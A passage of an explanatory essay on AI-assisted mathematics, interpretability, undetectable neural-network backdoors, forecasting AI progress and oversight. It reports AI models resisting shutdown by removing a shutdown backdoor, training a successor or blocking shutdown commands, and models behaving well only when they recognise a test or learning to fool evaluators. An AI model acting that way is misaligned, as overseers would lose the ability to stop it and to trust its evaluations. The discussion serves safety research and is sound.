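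A practical argument supports De Moura's view. Hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions are now theorems whether or not anyone can read the proof. Litt concluded, more modestly, that a proof too long for any human to follow would make mathematicians surer of something they already believed but would change their work little. If the proof were only badly explained, he thought many of them would try to decode it with the help of AI.

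Others think that a certificate does not serve the purpose of mathematics. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics, like the rest of science, is about the question "why?", and that Alpöge's release did not answer it at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, who had already written in 1994 that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether they enable people to think more clearly about mathematics.

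The two camps disagree more about when the work is finished than about the facts. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, observed that mathematicians have traditionally worked one step at a time, whereas physicists, chemists and biologists often find a result first and try to understand it afterwards. Yau expects AI to make mathematics more like those sciences, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*. On this view, an unexplained proof is more like an experimental result than a finished piece of mathematics. That seems to describe the situation in November well, when Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last.

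It also leaves open who will explain the proofs. Kontorovich said in the film that he does mathematics because he wants to understand, and that if an AI handed him a gigantic proof he would ask how it had done it. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects the AI to have a good answer. Language models have explained things to Brown that he did not know even in his own specialty, and he thinks they will surpass people at interpreting proofs as well as at finding them.

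The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In August, ChatGPT could not tell Yuen why an argument made sense, although Yuen knew exactly what to ask. In December, Holtz wrote the six-page note with help from ChatGPT, and the note explains part of a much harder proof. But Holtz started from other people's simplification and guide, and chose to explain the part that older mathematics could support. Nobody has yet reported that an AI has made the central inequality clear to a mathematician who did not already know most of the ingredients.

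## Can the system itself be understood from the inside?

Mathematicians can analyze an AI's proof because it is written in a language that people designed. But nobody decided what each weight should mean in the network that produced the proof. In Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, Thomas Fel, who studies AI systems that interpret images, calls such a network "a glass box" instead of a black box. Researchers can see all the weights but don't yet know what they mean.

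### What the weights contain

A network's basic units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, its activation function, to the total. One such rule, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If a neuron with weights 2 and −1 receives 3 and 4, the total is 6 − 4 = 2, and it passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2, and it passes on 0. Under the slowdown conjecture, a person would have time to do this arithmetic for a whole network. But the sums aren't labelled with what they represent, so after 175 billion multiplications the person would know GPT-3's next word without knowing why the network produced it.

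Older AI programs often kept facts in a database, where a person could look up the capital of France. Modern networks have no such list, as Aaronson explains in a comment under his post *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), which asks how theoretical computer science could help make AI safe. Everything a network knows is statistical, and it is hard even to define which facts it knows, beyond what it says in a given conversation.

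Interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and internal activity to learn what goes on inside it. Aaronson asks what someone can learn from the weights in polynomial time that they couldn't learn by feeding in inputs and watching the outputs.

### Questions with no quick answer

Some questions about a network are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Aaronson's example is whether any input makes the network output 1.

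The sumcheck example, with its 330 conditions on 100 yes-or-no variables, shows why. A neuron can test the condition "x or y or z" by adding the three values and outputting 1 if the total is at least 1. (A condition with "not x" needs a negative weight.) The network has 330 of these neurons, one for each condition, and a final neuron that outputs 1 only if all the others do. Asking whether any input makes this network output 1 is therefore the same as asking whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Nobody knows a method for answering this that is fast for every such list of conditions.

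A person could understand all 331 neurons in this network, since one sentence is enough to describe what each does, and still be unable to say whether the network ever outputs 1. So knowing what every part does is sometimes not enough to know what the whole can do. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many lists of conditions are easy to settle.

### Hiding something on purpose

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone with a secret can trigger. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues argued in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the trainer of certain kinds of network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even a test that examines every weight. The guarantee holds only if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. Goldwasser and her colleagues called the result a proof of concept and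 left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

Other researchers have since found technical problems. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that, in one of the constructions, people without the secret can achieve the same effect as its holder, and do it better, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power. The constructions meant to withstand an examiner who sees the weights also cover only networks with a single hidden layer. Aaronson thinks more work is needed to clarify the situation.

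Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a class of deeper networks whose first layer has fixed random weights. Anyone with the trainer's secret can change any input substantially while barely changing the output. Tampered and honest networks have almost the same distribution of weights, so no examination, however long, can reliably tell them apart. This is possible because honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, though no efficient method can find those pairs if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

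A hidden backdoor could also serve a good purpose. Aaronson imagines a shutdown phrase that the AI could not find in its own weights without an astronomical amount of time. In that case the AI would be no better than people at reading itself. But he points out that the AI may still be able to remove a backdoor it cannot detect. It could train a successor that lacks the backdoor, or surround itself with code that blocks anything resembling a shutdown command.

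### Does every coincidence have a short reason?

Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, asked a question about networks in which nobody has deliberately hidden anything. Suppose a network with random weights takes 2n binary digits and produces n numbers. With n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million. If each number is as likely to be negative as positive, all ten are negative for one input in 1,024, so one expects about 1,000 such inputs. Aaronson suggests thinking of an all-negative output as the disaster people want to rule out. If the outputs for different inputs are independent, the chance that a random network has no such input is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

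Now suppose a network has no such input. For n = 10, a computer can confirm this by trying all million inputs. For n = 100 there are about 10⁶⁰ inputs, which is too many to try, and in a typical random network only about one in 10³⁰ gives an all-negative output, so a sample wouldn't settle the matter either. Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture is that whenever a network has no such input, there is a short reason why, which a computer can check quickly. For example, the weights leading to the second output might be the weights leading to the first with all the signs reversed. The two outputs would then always be opposites and could never both be negative. A computer could check this just by comparing the two lists of weights.

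The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states the conjecture formally, for circuits of simple logical operations that can run backwards. The checker must accept some explanation for every circuit with the rare property, and must reject all explanations for 99% of random circuits. Because it may wrongly accept an explanation for up to 1% of random circuits, an accepted explanation is weaker than a proof. Without this allowance, the conjecture would be equivalent to a claim that few theorists believe, that every "no" answer to an NP question has a short proof, as every "yes" answer does.

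The case for the conjecture begins with Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one.

Counting the possible networks supports part of this. A trillion binary digits can describe at most 2 to the power of a trillion different networks. For n = 100, the chance that a given network avoids all-negative outputs by luck is about 1 in 2 to the power of 1.8 × 10³⁰, so luck is very unlikely to produce even one such network of that size. Any that exist probably have some structure that accounts for the property. The disagreement is over whether a short explanation can always capture that structure.

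Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center reports that in experiments with small circuits, the reason a circuit had the rare property was immediately evident from looking at it. This is only mild evidence, because a small circuit has little room for an obscure reason. Aaronson, by contrast, suspects that the typical network with the property would have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

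If the conjecture is true, people may still not understand the explanations. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. The plan is for an algorithm to read it and calculate things that testing cannot reveal. Suppose a system fails only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ trials to expect one failure. An algorithm given the three conditions could estimate each probability from a few million trials and multiply them. People could then rely on the result without understanding anything about the network.

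### When is it a coincidence?

The figure of 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ depends on outputs for different inputs being nearly independent, and in many random networks they are not. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this condition holds by tracking the correlation between two inputs from layer to layer.

In a very wide random network with ReLU, two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 have correlations of about 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 after one, two and three further layers. The correlation keeps rising towards 1, so a deep network gives nearly the same outputs for every input. If the ten outputs never change, they are all negative in only one network in 1,024. In the other 1,023, no input makes all ten outputs negative, so this supposed coincidence is the normal case.

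The problem is that ReLU never gives a negative number, so its average output is above zero. When its inputs follow the standard bell curve, that average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If this constant is subtracted from the output, the correlations in the example fall to about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 instead, and continue towards 0. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average output over such inputs is zero. The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition without adjustment because it is symmetrical about zero.

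The proof relies on an approximation for very wide networks, and the width generally has to grow exponentially with the number of layers. It doesn't answer Christiano's question, but it identifies the neural networks about which the question makes sense. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about the answer. They write that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect them inside AI models. Either way, the inference from random networks to trained ones would need further support.

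### Could a summary of training replace the whole record?

An AI company can keep the training data and a record of every adjustment, as well as the finished weights. Some facts about the network may be easy to calculate from that record but hard to calculate from the weights. The record is enormous, and Neyman asked whether there is always a short "digest" of it that is quick to compute and makes the same facts just as easy to find.

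Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. In a small example, the training record is x = 1,000,003, and the trained model is the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 33, which is 8. Someone with the record can also calculate other facts, such as the remainders of 5ˣ and 7ˣ, which are 26 and 13. Since 33 = 3 × 11, these remainders depend only on the remainder when x is divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which is 3. Dividing 5³ = 125 and 7³ = 343 by 33 also leaves 26 and 13, so someone who knows only the 3 can calculate these facts without the full record.

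Computing the digest from the record requires the number 20, which comes from the factors of 33. If we replace 33 with a 617-digit product of two secret primes, a computer with the record can still calculate every remainder quickly, and a short digest still exists. But nobody knows how to compute that digest, or an equivalent one, without factoring the large number.

This doesn't prove that no such digest can be computed. The example also fails against quantum computers, which could factor the number. A reader, Geoffroy Couteau, proposed a version meant to resist them. Aaronson liked it but noted that somebody would have to know a secret key and withhold it from the people doing the training, which is hard to interpret for a real network. It is also not known whether real training resembles this arithmetic.

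The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid having to decipher a finished network by building an explanation while the network trains. It would accept a procedure that took as long as the training, which might double the cost. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a reason to watch training instead of examining the finished network: most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does with each input. By their own account, the researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning observed structure into a usable explanation. They have made more progress on random networks, where they believe they can estimate the average output from the weights at least as efficiently as by testing.

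### What researchers can read in trained networks

For years many researchers thought it was hopeless to study single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread this neuron and that it detects a V-shaped contour cats and cars share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, and rounded shapes suppress it.

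Cammarata has also studied language models, and by 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that with modern AI tools he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Chance variation in a sample that size is about four percentage points either way, too little to explain the difference. But having one main meaning is not quite the same as having been interpreted, and the 70% figure depends on how loosely one defines "one main meaning".

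IBTimes UK also describes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, which counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Nearly 90% of these sides appear to have one main function, roughly 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are unexplained. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures of meanings.

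One way to settle such disputes is to test whether a description of a neuron makes correct predictions. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used several such tests. They measure whether the description is good enough to pick out texts that activate the neuron, predict how strongly it responds, and guide the writing of new texts that activate it. One neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which someone who tested the label "Colorado" on a few hundred texts might never come across.

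Such tests show when a neuron is active but not what it contributes to the model's answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied those contributions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, which looks arbitrary. In both cases, it adds the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John.

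Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making the model recall a fact incorrectly usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a person may be able to trace how the network arrives at a fact, even though it has no entry for that fact that they could look up.

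Some researchers try to read many neurons at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe in ordinary English another model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes a text. They trained a second model to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries the information in the activations, but not that its sentences are true. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined, so even a repeated theme needs independent confirmation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the descriptions suggested that Anthropic's model Claude had recognized 26% of the problems as a test.

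In a stricter trial, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers would not want. Agents with the English descriptions did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is good evidence that the descriptions help investigators, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one nobody knows about.

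None of this work measures how much of a large model's behaviour people can explain, and the share of neurons with a label is not a substitute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats completeness, or how much of a behaviour the identified parts account for, as a separate test. Even a complete explanation can be useless to people, because a faithful account of a computation can be too large to understand, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This can be true even if most neurons have a job that people can name, because knowing each neuron's job doesn't explain how thousands of them work together.

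Nanda mainly worries about these combinations. He suggests that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the 331-neuron network shows that the worry is sound in principle, because people may be unable to say what that network can do even though each of its neurons has exactly one meaning.

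### What the worst case means for trained networks

The limits on reading weights matter most when the supplier of a network may want to deceive the person examining it. A customer who buys the kind of network Bogdanov and colleagues describe cannot rule out a backdoor by studying the weights, so they have to trust or supervise the people who trained it.

Hidden inputs are dangerous mainly when someone has the key to finding them. If everyone involved in the training was honest, the theorems give little reason to think that the network contains anything dangerous. With few exceptions, cryptographic hiding takes careful, deliberate design, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the most general methods for neural networks as far from practical. One exception is that their honestly trained networks contain pairs of inputs that no efficient search can find. But for the same reason, ordinary use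 is extremely unlikely to come across such an input, and an attacker could not find it either.

Training can still produce concealment that nobody planned. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that training has heavily optimised a model's weights to look good to us, "and quite possibly to fool us". A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would be an example, and no cryptography would be needed. Nobody has proved that such behaviour must be hard or must be easy to find in the weights.

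Rare failures raise a similar problem. A failure that happens once in ten million uses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million tests, but with a billion uses a day it would happen about a hundred times daily. Enough testing would reveal it, so no theorem rules out finding it. Whether people find it before release depends on how much they test and how good their tools are for examining the system's internals.

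## How well can people forecast what AI systems will discover and do?

People who forecast what AI will be able to do next year give each forecast a probability and later compare the forecasts with what happened. They rarely start by examining a model's weights.

Some forecasts are about trends, such as how the world's computing power or the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) will change over time. Others are about events, such as whether an AI system will solve a particular problem by a particular date. People can also try to forecast the content of a discovery, such as the solution itself.

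A forecast can get an event and its date right but the details wrong. On 20 July 2026 a social-media user called Myk posted an imaginary diary of the coming months, which Mowshowitz reprints. The entry for 21 November 2026 announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities did vouch for a proof that day. But the diary's proof fits in a tweet, while the real one filled 17 million lines. So many people post guesses about AI that a few will name the right day by luck.

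### How far off were forecasts of benchmark scores?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament. The 169 participants were either experts in relevant fields or superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. They gave probabilities on 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The table shows the probabilities they gave to things AI systems later did.

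| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four outcomes weren't independent, because faster general progress raises every score at once. The forecasters probably made one large mistake about the speed of progress rather than four separate ones. Treating the outcomes as independent would overstate how unlikely all four were, putting the chance at about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters'.

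Experts and superforecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated carbon removal. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than the program. The Institute explains that the program did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that changed slowly or unlikely events that never happened.

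People also expected too little of AI in other forecasting contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. Professional forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2021, and forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts were even further off. In the 2022 tournament, however, the experts came closer on AI than the superforecasters did, so neither group has been reliably better.

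Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

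*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, new data had raised that to about 75%. At those rates, a year of predicted progress takes 16 to 18 months, so the scenario is still useful as a rough guide to what is coming.

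Trends in the inputs to AI seem easier to predict than trends in its capabilities. In March 2025 Todd argued that four drivers of progress, including larger training runs and giving models more computing time to answer each question, would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But Todd's numerical projections of AI capabilities by the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, were too low.

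Forecasters have no trend to extend when a benchmark is new. The ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Forecasters that month had one data point and had to estimate the rate of progress from older tests. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, a result ARC Prize verified, on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A forecast that no model would reach 100% in 2026 was therefore wrong by November if it counted the adapted setup, but still correct in early December if it counted only the standard one.

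FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, was also nearly saturated within fourteen months. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A benchmark can no longer measure further progress at that level, so forecasters need a harder test, which again has no past scores to base forecasts on.

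### When will AI solve a given problem?

Forecasts of dates have missed by much more. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that only days before Alpöge announced the proof, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035. In July the estimate had still been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz adds that many users don't update their forecasts regularly, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

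Some people did expect it. On 21 December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that there would be a proof by the end of 2026, and he won six weeks before the deadline. Claude did badly. When someone asked for the probability of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". According to Mowshowitz, its main mistake was to ignore that someone who asks about such a short period may have a reason to.

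The Riemann forecasts attract attention because they failed, while the many correct forecasts that AI would not solve a problem are rarely written about. A question that researchers chose in advance is a fairer test. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize (*Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey, and the Riemann proof followed two months later.

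The median expert was right that it would probably happen, but the date was a surprise. If the experts had assumed the same chance every year, a 60% chance by 2040 would be about 6% a year. Murphy and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed a great deal. About half of the variation in all the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

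Researchers can't yet score the forecasts that matter most, such as the date of human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median forecast was 2061 in a survey of AI researchers published in 2018 and 2047 in a 2023 survey. The researchers may have learned something from the progress in between. But 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and the paper also cites an older finding that people have tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they are asked.

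These events are hard to foresee even for people who work inside AI companies. In late November, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck called one of the company's results something "I never thought I would see in my lifetime", according to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026).

It has also been hard to predict what else a system will be able to do once it has reached a milestone. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, who later helped to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, said that an AI able to prove it was not one "I'd want to meet", because mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Now that the proof exists, people still disagree about what to expect next. Häggström continues to take roughly Sutherland's view, on the grounds that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to improve AI. Understanding AI considers it possible that the skill barely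 extends beyond mathematics and coding, so that AI models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and yet struggle to plan a wedding.

### Aaronson, Fortnow and P versus NP

Aaronson has published his expectations for 18 years, so we can follow how one expert's forecasts changed. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he guessed that reaching human-level AI would be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", while allowing for surprises. He did not expect the Singularity by 2045, or even by 2300. His main reason was that even the greatest researchers could not usefully estimate how far away the solution to a very hard problem was.

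If that is true, it is a reason to have no idea when human-level AI will arrive, not to guess that it is centuries away. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments, writing that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before they arrived. Another reader, Michael Vassar, could think of essentially no goal that people had reached through millennia of steady progress.

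In September 2025 Aaronson and Freek Witteveen released the first of Aaronson's papers in which an AI had supplied a key technical step. They needed to show that a certain quantity could not stay extremely close to 1 for long. According to Aaronson's account in *The QMA Singularity*, GPT5-Thinking's first answer was wrong. He explained why, and within half an hour the model had suggested a function that worked. He had tried similar problems on the previous year's models and got much worse results. When he wrote this account, he thought AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

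In an August 2026 post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson wrote that this was "pretty clearly the last year" of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science in its familiar style. On 25 November, he had just learned of OpenAI's proof that no method of matrix multiplication can beat the exponent 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof that P differs from NP "is not far". OpenAI's proof made him more optimistic because he had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving that P differs from NP.

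Eight days later, on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicted no proof in Fortnow's lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network with every possible setting of its weights, and nobody has a good approach to that. Fortnow compared pointing AI models at the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. A reader, Patrick, objected that AI might soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months, so being sure that it will fail would be like being sure that people would fail for centuries. Patrick gave the example of the Kepler conjecture, which people eventually proved although it also required ruling out every possible denser arrangement of spheres.

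Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P differs from NP and disagree only about when someone will prove it. Both know the field thoroughly and had access to the same November results. Each has expected too little of AI before, which is some reason to doubt Fortnow's confidence. But Aaronson wrote at the end of an extraordinary week, and people can overreact to such weeks. At about the same time, the price on real-money prediction markets for someone settling the problem before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction. Both experts' forecasts will be hard to score, because Aaronson's "not far" has no date and Fortnow's prediction, though it could fail next year, can't come true for decades.

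### Can anyone foresee what a solution will say?

Forecasters sometimes get the answer itself right, as mathematicians did with the Riemann hypothesis. They did worse with the matrix multiplication exponent. Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it was 2. He doubted this only because he saw no strong argument in either direction, and even he was surprised that the value turned out to be a fraction.

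There was a similar surprise the same evening about the Fourier transform, a calculation that separates a signal into its component frequencies. Since the 1960s, the standard method had needed about N log N steps for N numbers. OpenAI's paper shows that the calculation actually requires close to N times the square root of log N steps. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million.

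The reasons behind an answer are much harder to predict than the answer, though one test of AI models seems at first to suggest the opposite. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports how well models predicted scientific advances that came after their training data ended. When GPT-5.4 chose the mechanism behind a future advance from a list, it was right 79.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing. All the models were close to chance at predicting whether an advance would happen at all, and poor at predicting when.

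But the people who set the test had written the right mechanism into the list, so the models only had to recognise it. When the models had to describe a solution themselves, even GPT-5.4 averaged only 5.04 out of 10.

A vague forecast of what a discovery will contain can still be correct. Tao was right in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new mathematics or a new connection. But a forecast detailed enough for someone to check the argument would itself have been a proof, whether a person or an AI made it.

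### Understanding something afterwards

Aaronson could tell at once that GPT5-Thinking's function worked, and he later wrote that it "should have" been obvious to him and Witteveen. He thought they would have solved the problem themselves within a week or two. After he published the story, a reader, Phillip Harris, proposed a better function, which seemed to simplify the argument and solve one of the paper's open problems. Within days, people understood the idea well enough to improve it, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted it.

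The gap between what people can predict and what they can understand is wider over longer periods. A person living in 1500 could perhaps have learned how a nuclear bomb works. A teacher would explain that certain atoms split when hit by a tiny particle, and that each one releases more of these particles, which split more atoms. Anyone who could keep doubling a number could then see that, if every split causes two others, the eightieth round alone splits about 1.2 × 10²⁴ atoms, or nearly half a kilogram of uranium.

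Yet nobody in 1500 could have foreseen the bomb, because nobody knew that atoms could split, or had any way to find out. The lesson depends on a teacher who already has the knowledge. It would also do little to prepare the pupil for other inventions, such as the computer. So even if Aaronson's slowdown conjecture is true, and people could understand everything an AI discovers, each discovery might still surprise them.

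One objection is that the lesson is unrealistic. Most people in 1500 could not read, and many could do only the simplest sums. They could have spent a day in a modern weapons factory and left with no idea what it was for. They would have needed textbooks and years of schooling to understand the talk of particles.

This is a good objection to the idea that they could have understood the bomb quickly, but a weaker one to the claim that they could have understood it in principle. A child born in 1500 and sent to a modern school would presumably learn physics as well as children do now. The delay still matters in practice, because people who need ten years of lessons to understand a weapon can't use that understanding in a war that will be over in a month.

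The example is also limited because people discovered everything the pupil would learn about the bomb, so we already know that humans can understand it. We don't know this about discoveries that an AI might make on its own, especially if it makes several centuries' worth of them in a short time.

### Limits on any forecaster

AI systems are becoming good forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that they had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's test (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. These systems can read far more than a person can. One checked election results in Amharic to answer a question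 about Ethiopia. Developers can also have them forecast past events using only the information available beforehand, then use the errors to improve them.

Most of these questions concern politics, business and other public events. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested the models about a year ago, they did much worse on "if" questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute think AI has improved but is still behind the best superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. People who must decide whether to release a new AI system mostly need answers to "if" questions.

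Greater intelligence will not remove every limit on forecasting, because some forecasts fail for lack of information. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. If a forecaster knows the position to within the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty is 5¹² (about 244 million) times as large, or 2.4 centimetres. That is about the size of a disk, so the forecaster no longer knows which disk the ball will hit next. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so 12 bounces is the limit for any forecaster.

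Better instruments extend the forecast only slightly. A forecaster who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces. Measuring the position a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces. Systems like this, in which tiny differences grow until they determine what happens, are called chaotic, and more thinking can't make up for the missing precision.

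Mathematical truths aren't chaotic, so chaos would not stop a forecaster from working out whether P equals NP. Chaos may still limit forecasts of when someone will prove the answer, since the date could depend on small accidents, such as which idea a mathematician tries on a given day.

Chaos also limits control less than it limits prediction. A pinball player with fast enough flippers needs to predict only the next bounce or two before correcting the ball's course. A machine that tracked the ball closely could keep it in play for a thousand bounces, even though it could not have predicted at the start where the thirteenth would be.

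## What can oversight rest on when actions cannot be predicted?

Oversight is how people judge, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Once they release a system, they often can't correct it after each action, because it may take thousands of actions before anyone looks. If Vinge's Principle holds, they also can't approve the actions of a system more capable than they are one by one in advance, because nobody could list them all. They have to rely on what they know of its goals, on limits to what it can do, and on checking its work.

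### Approving a system without knowing its moves

IBM's programmers could trust Deep Blue to play for a win because they knew it searched through possible continuations and picked the one its scoring rules rated highest. Arbital uses the term Vingean reflection for this kind of reasoning about a system whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict. The system may be the reasoner itself. For example, a program deciding whether to think for another minute doesn't know what it will come up with.

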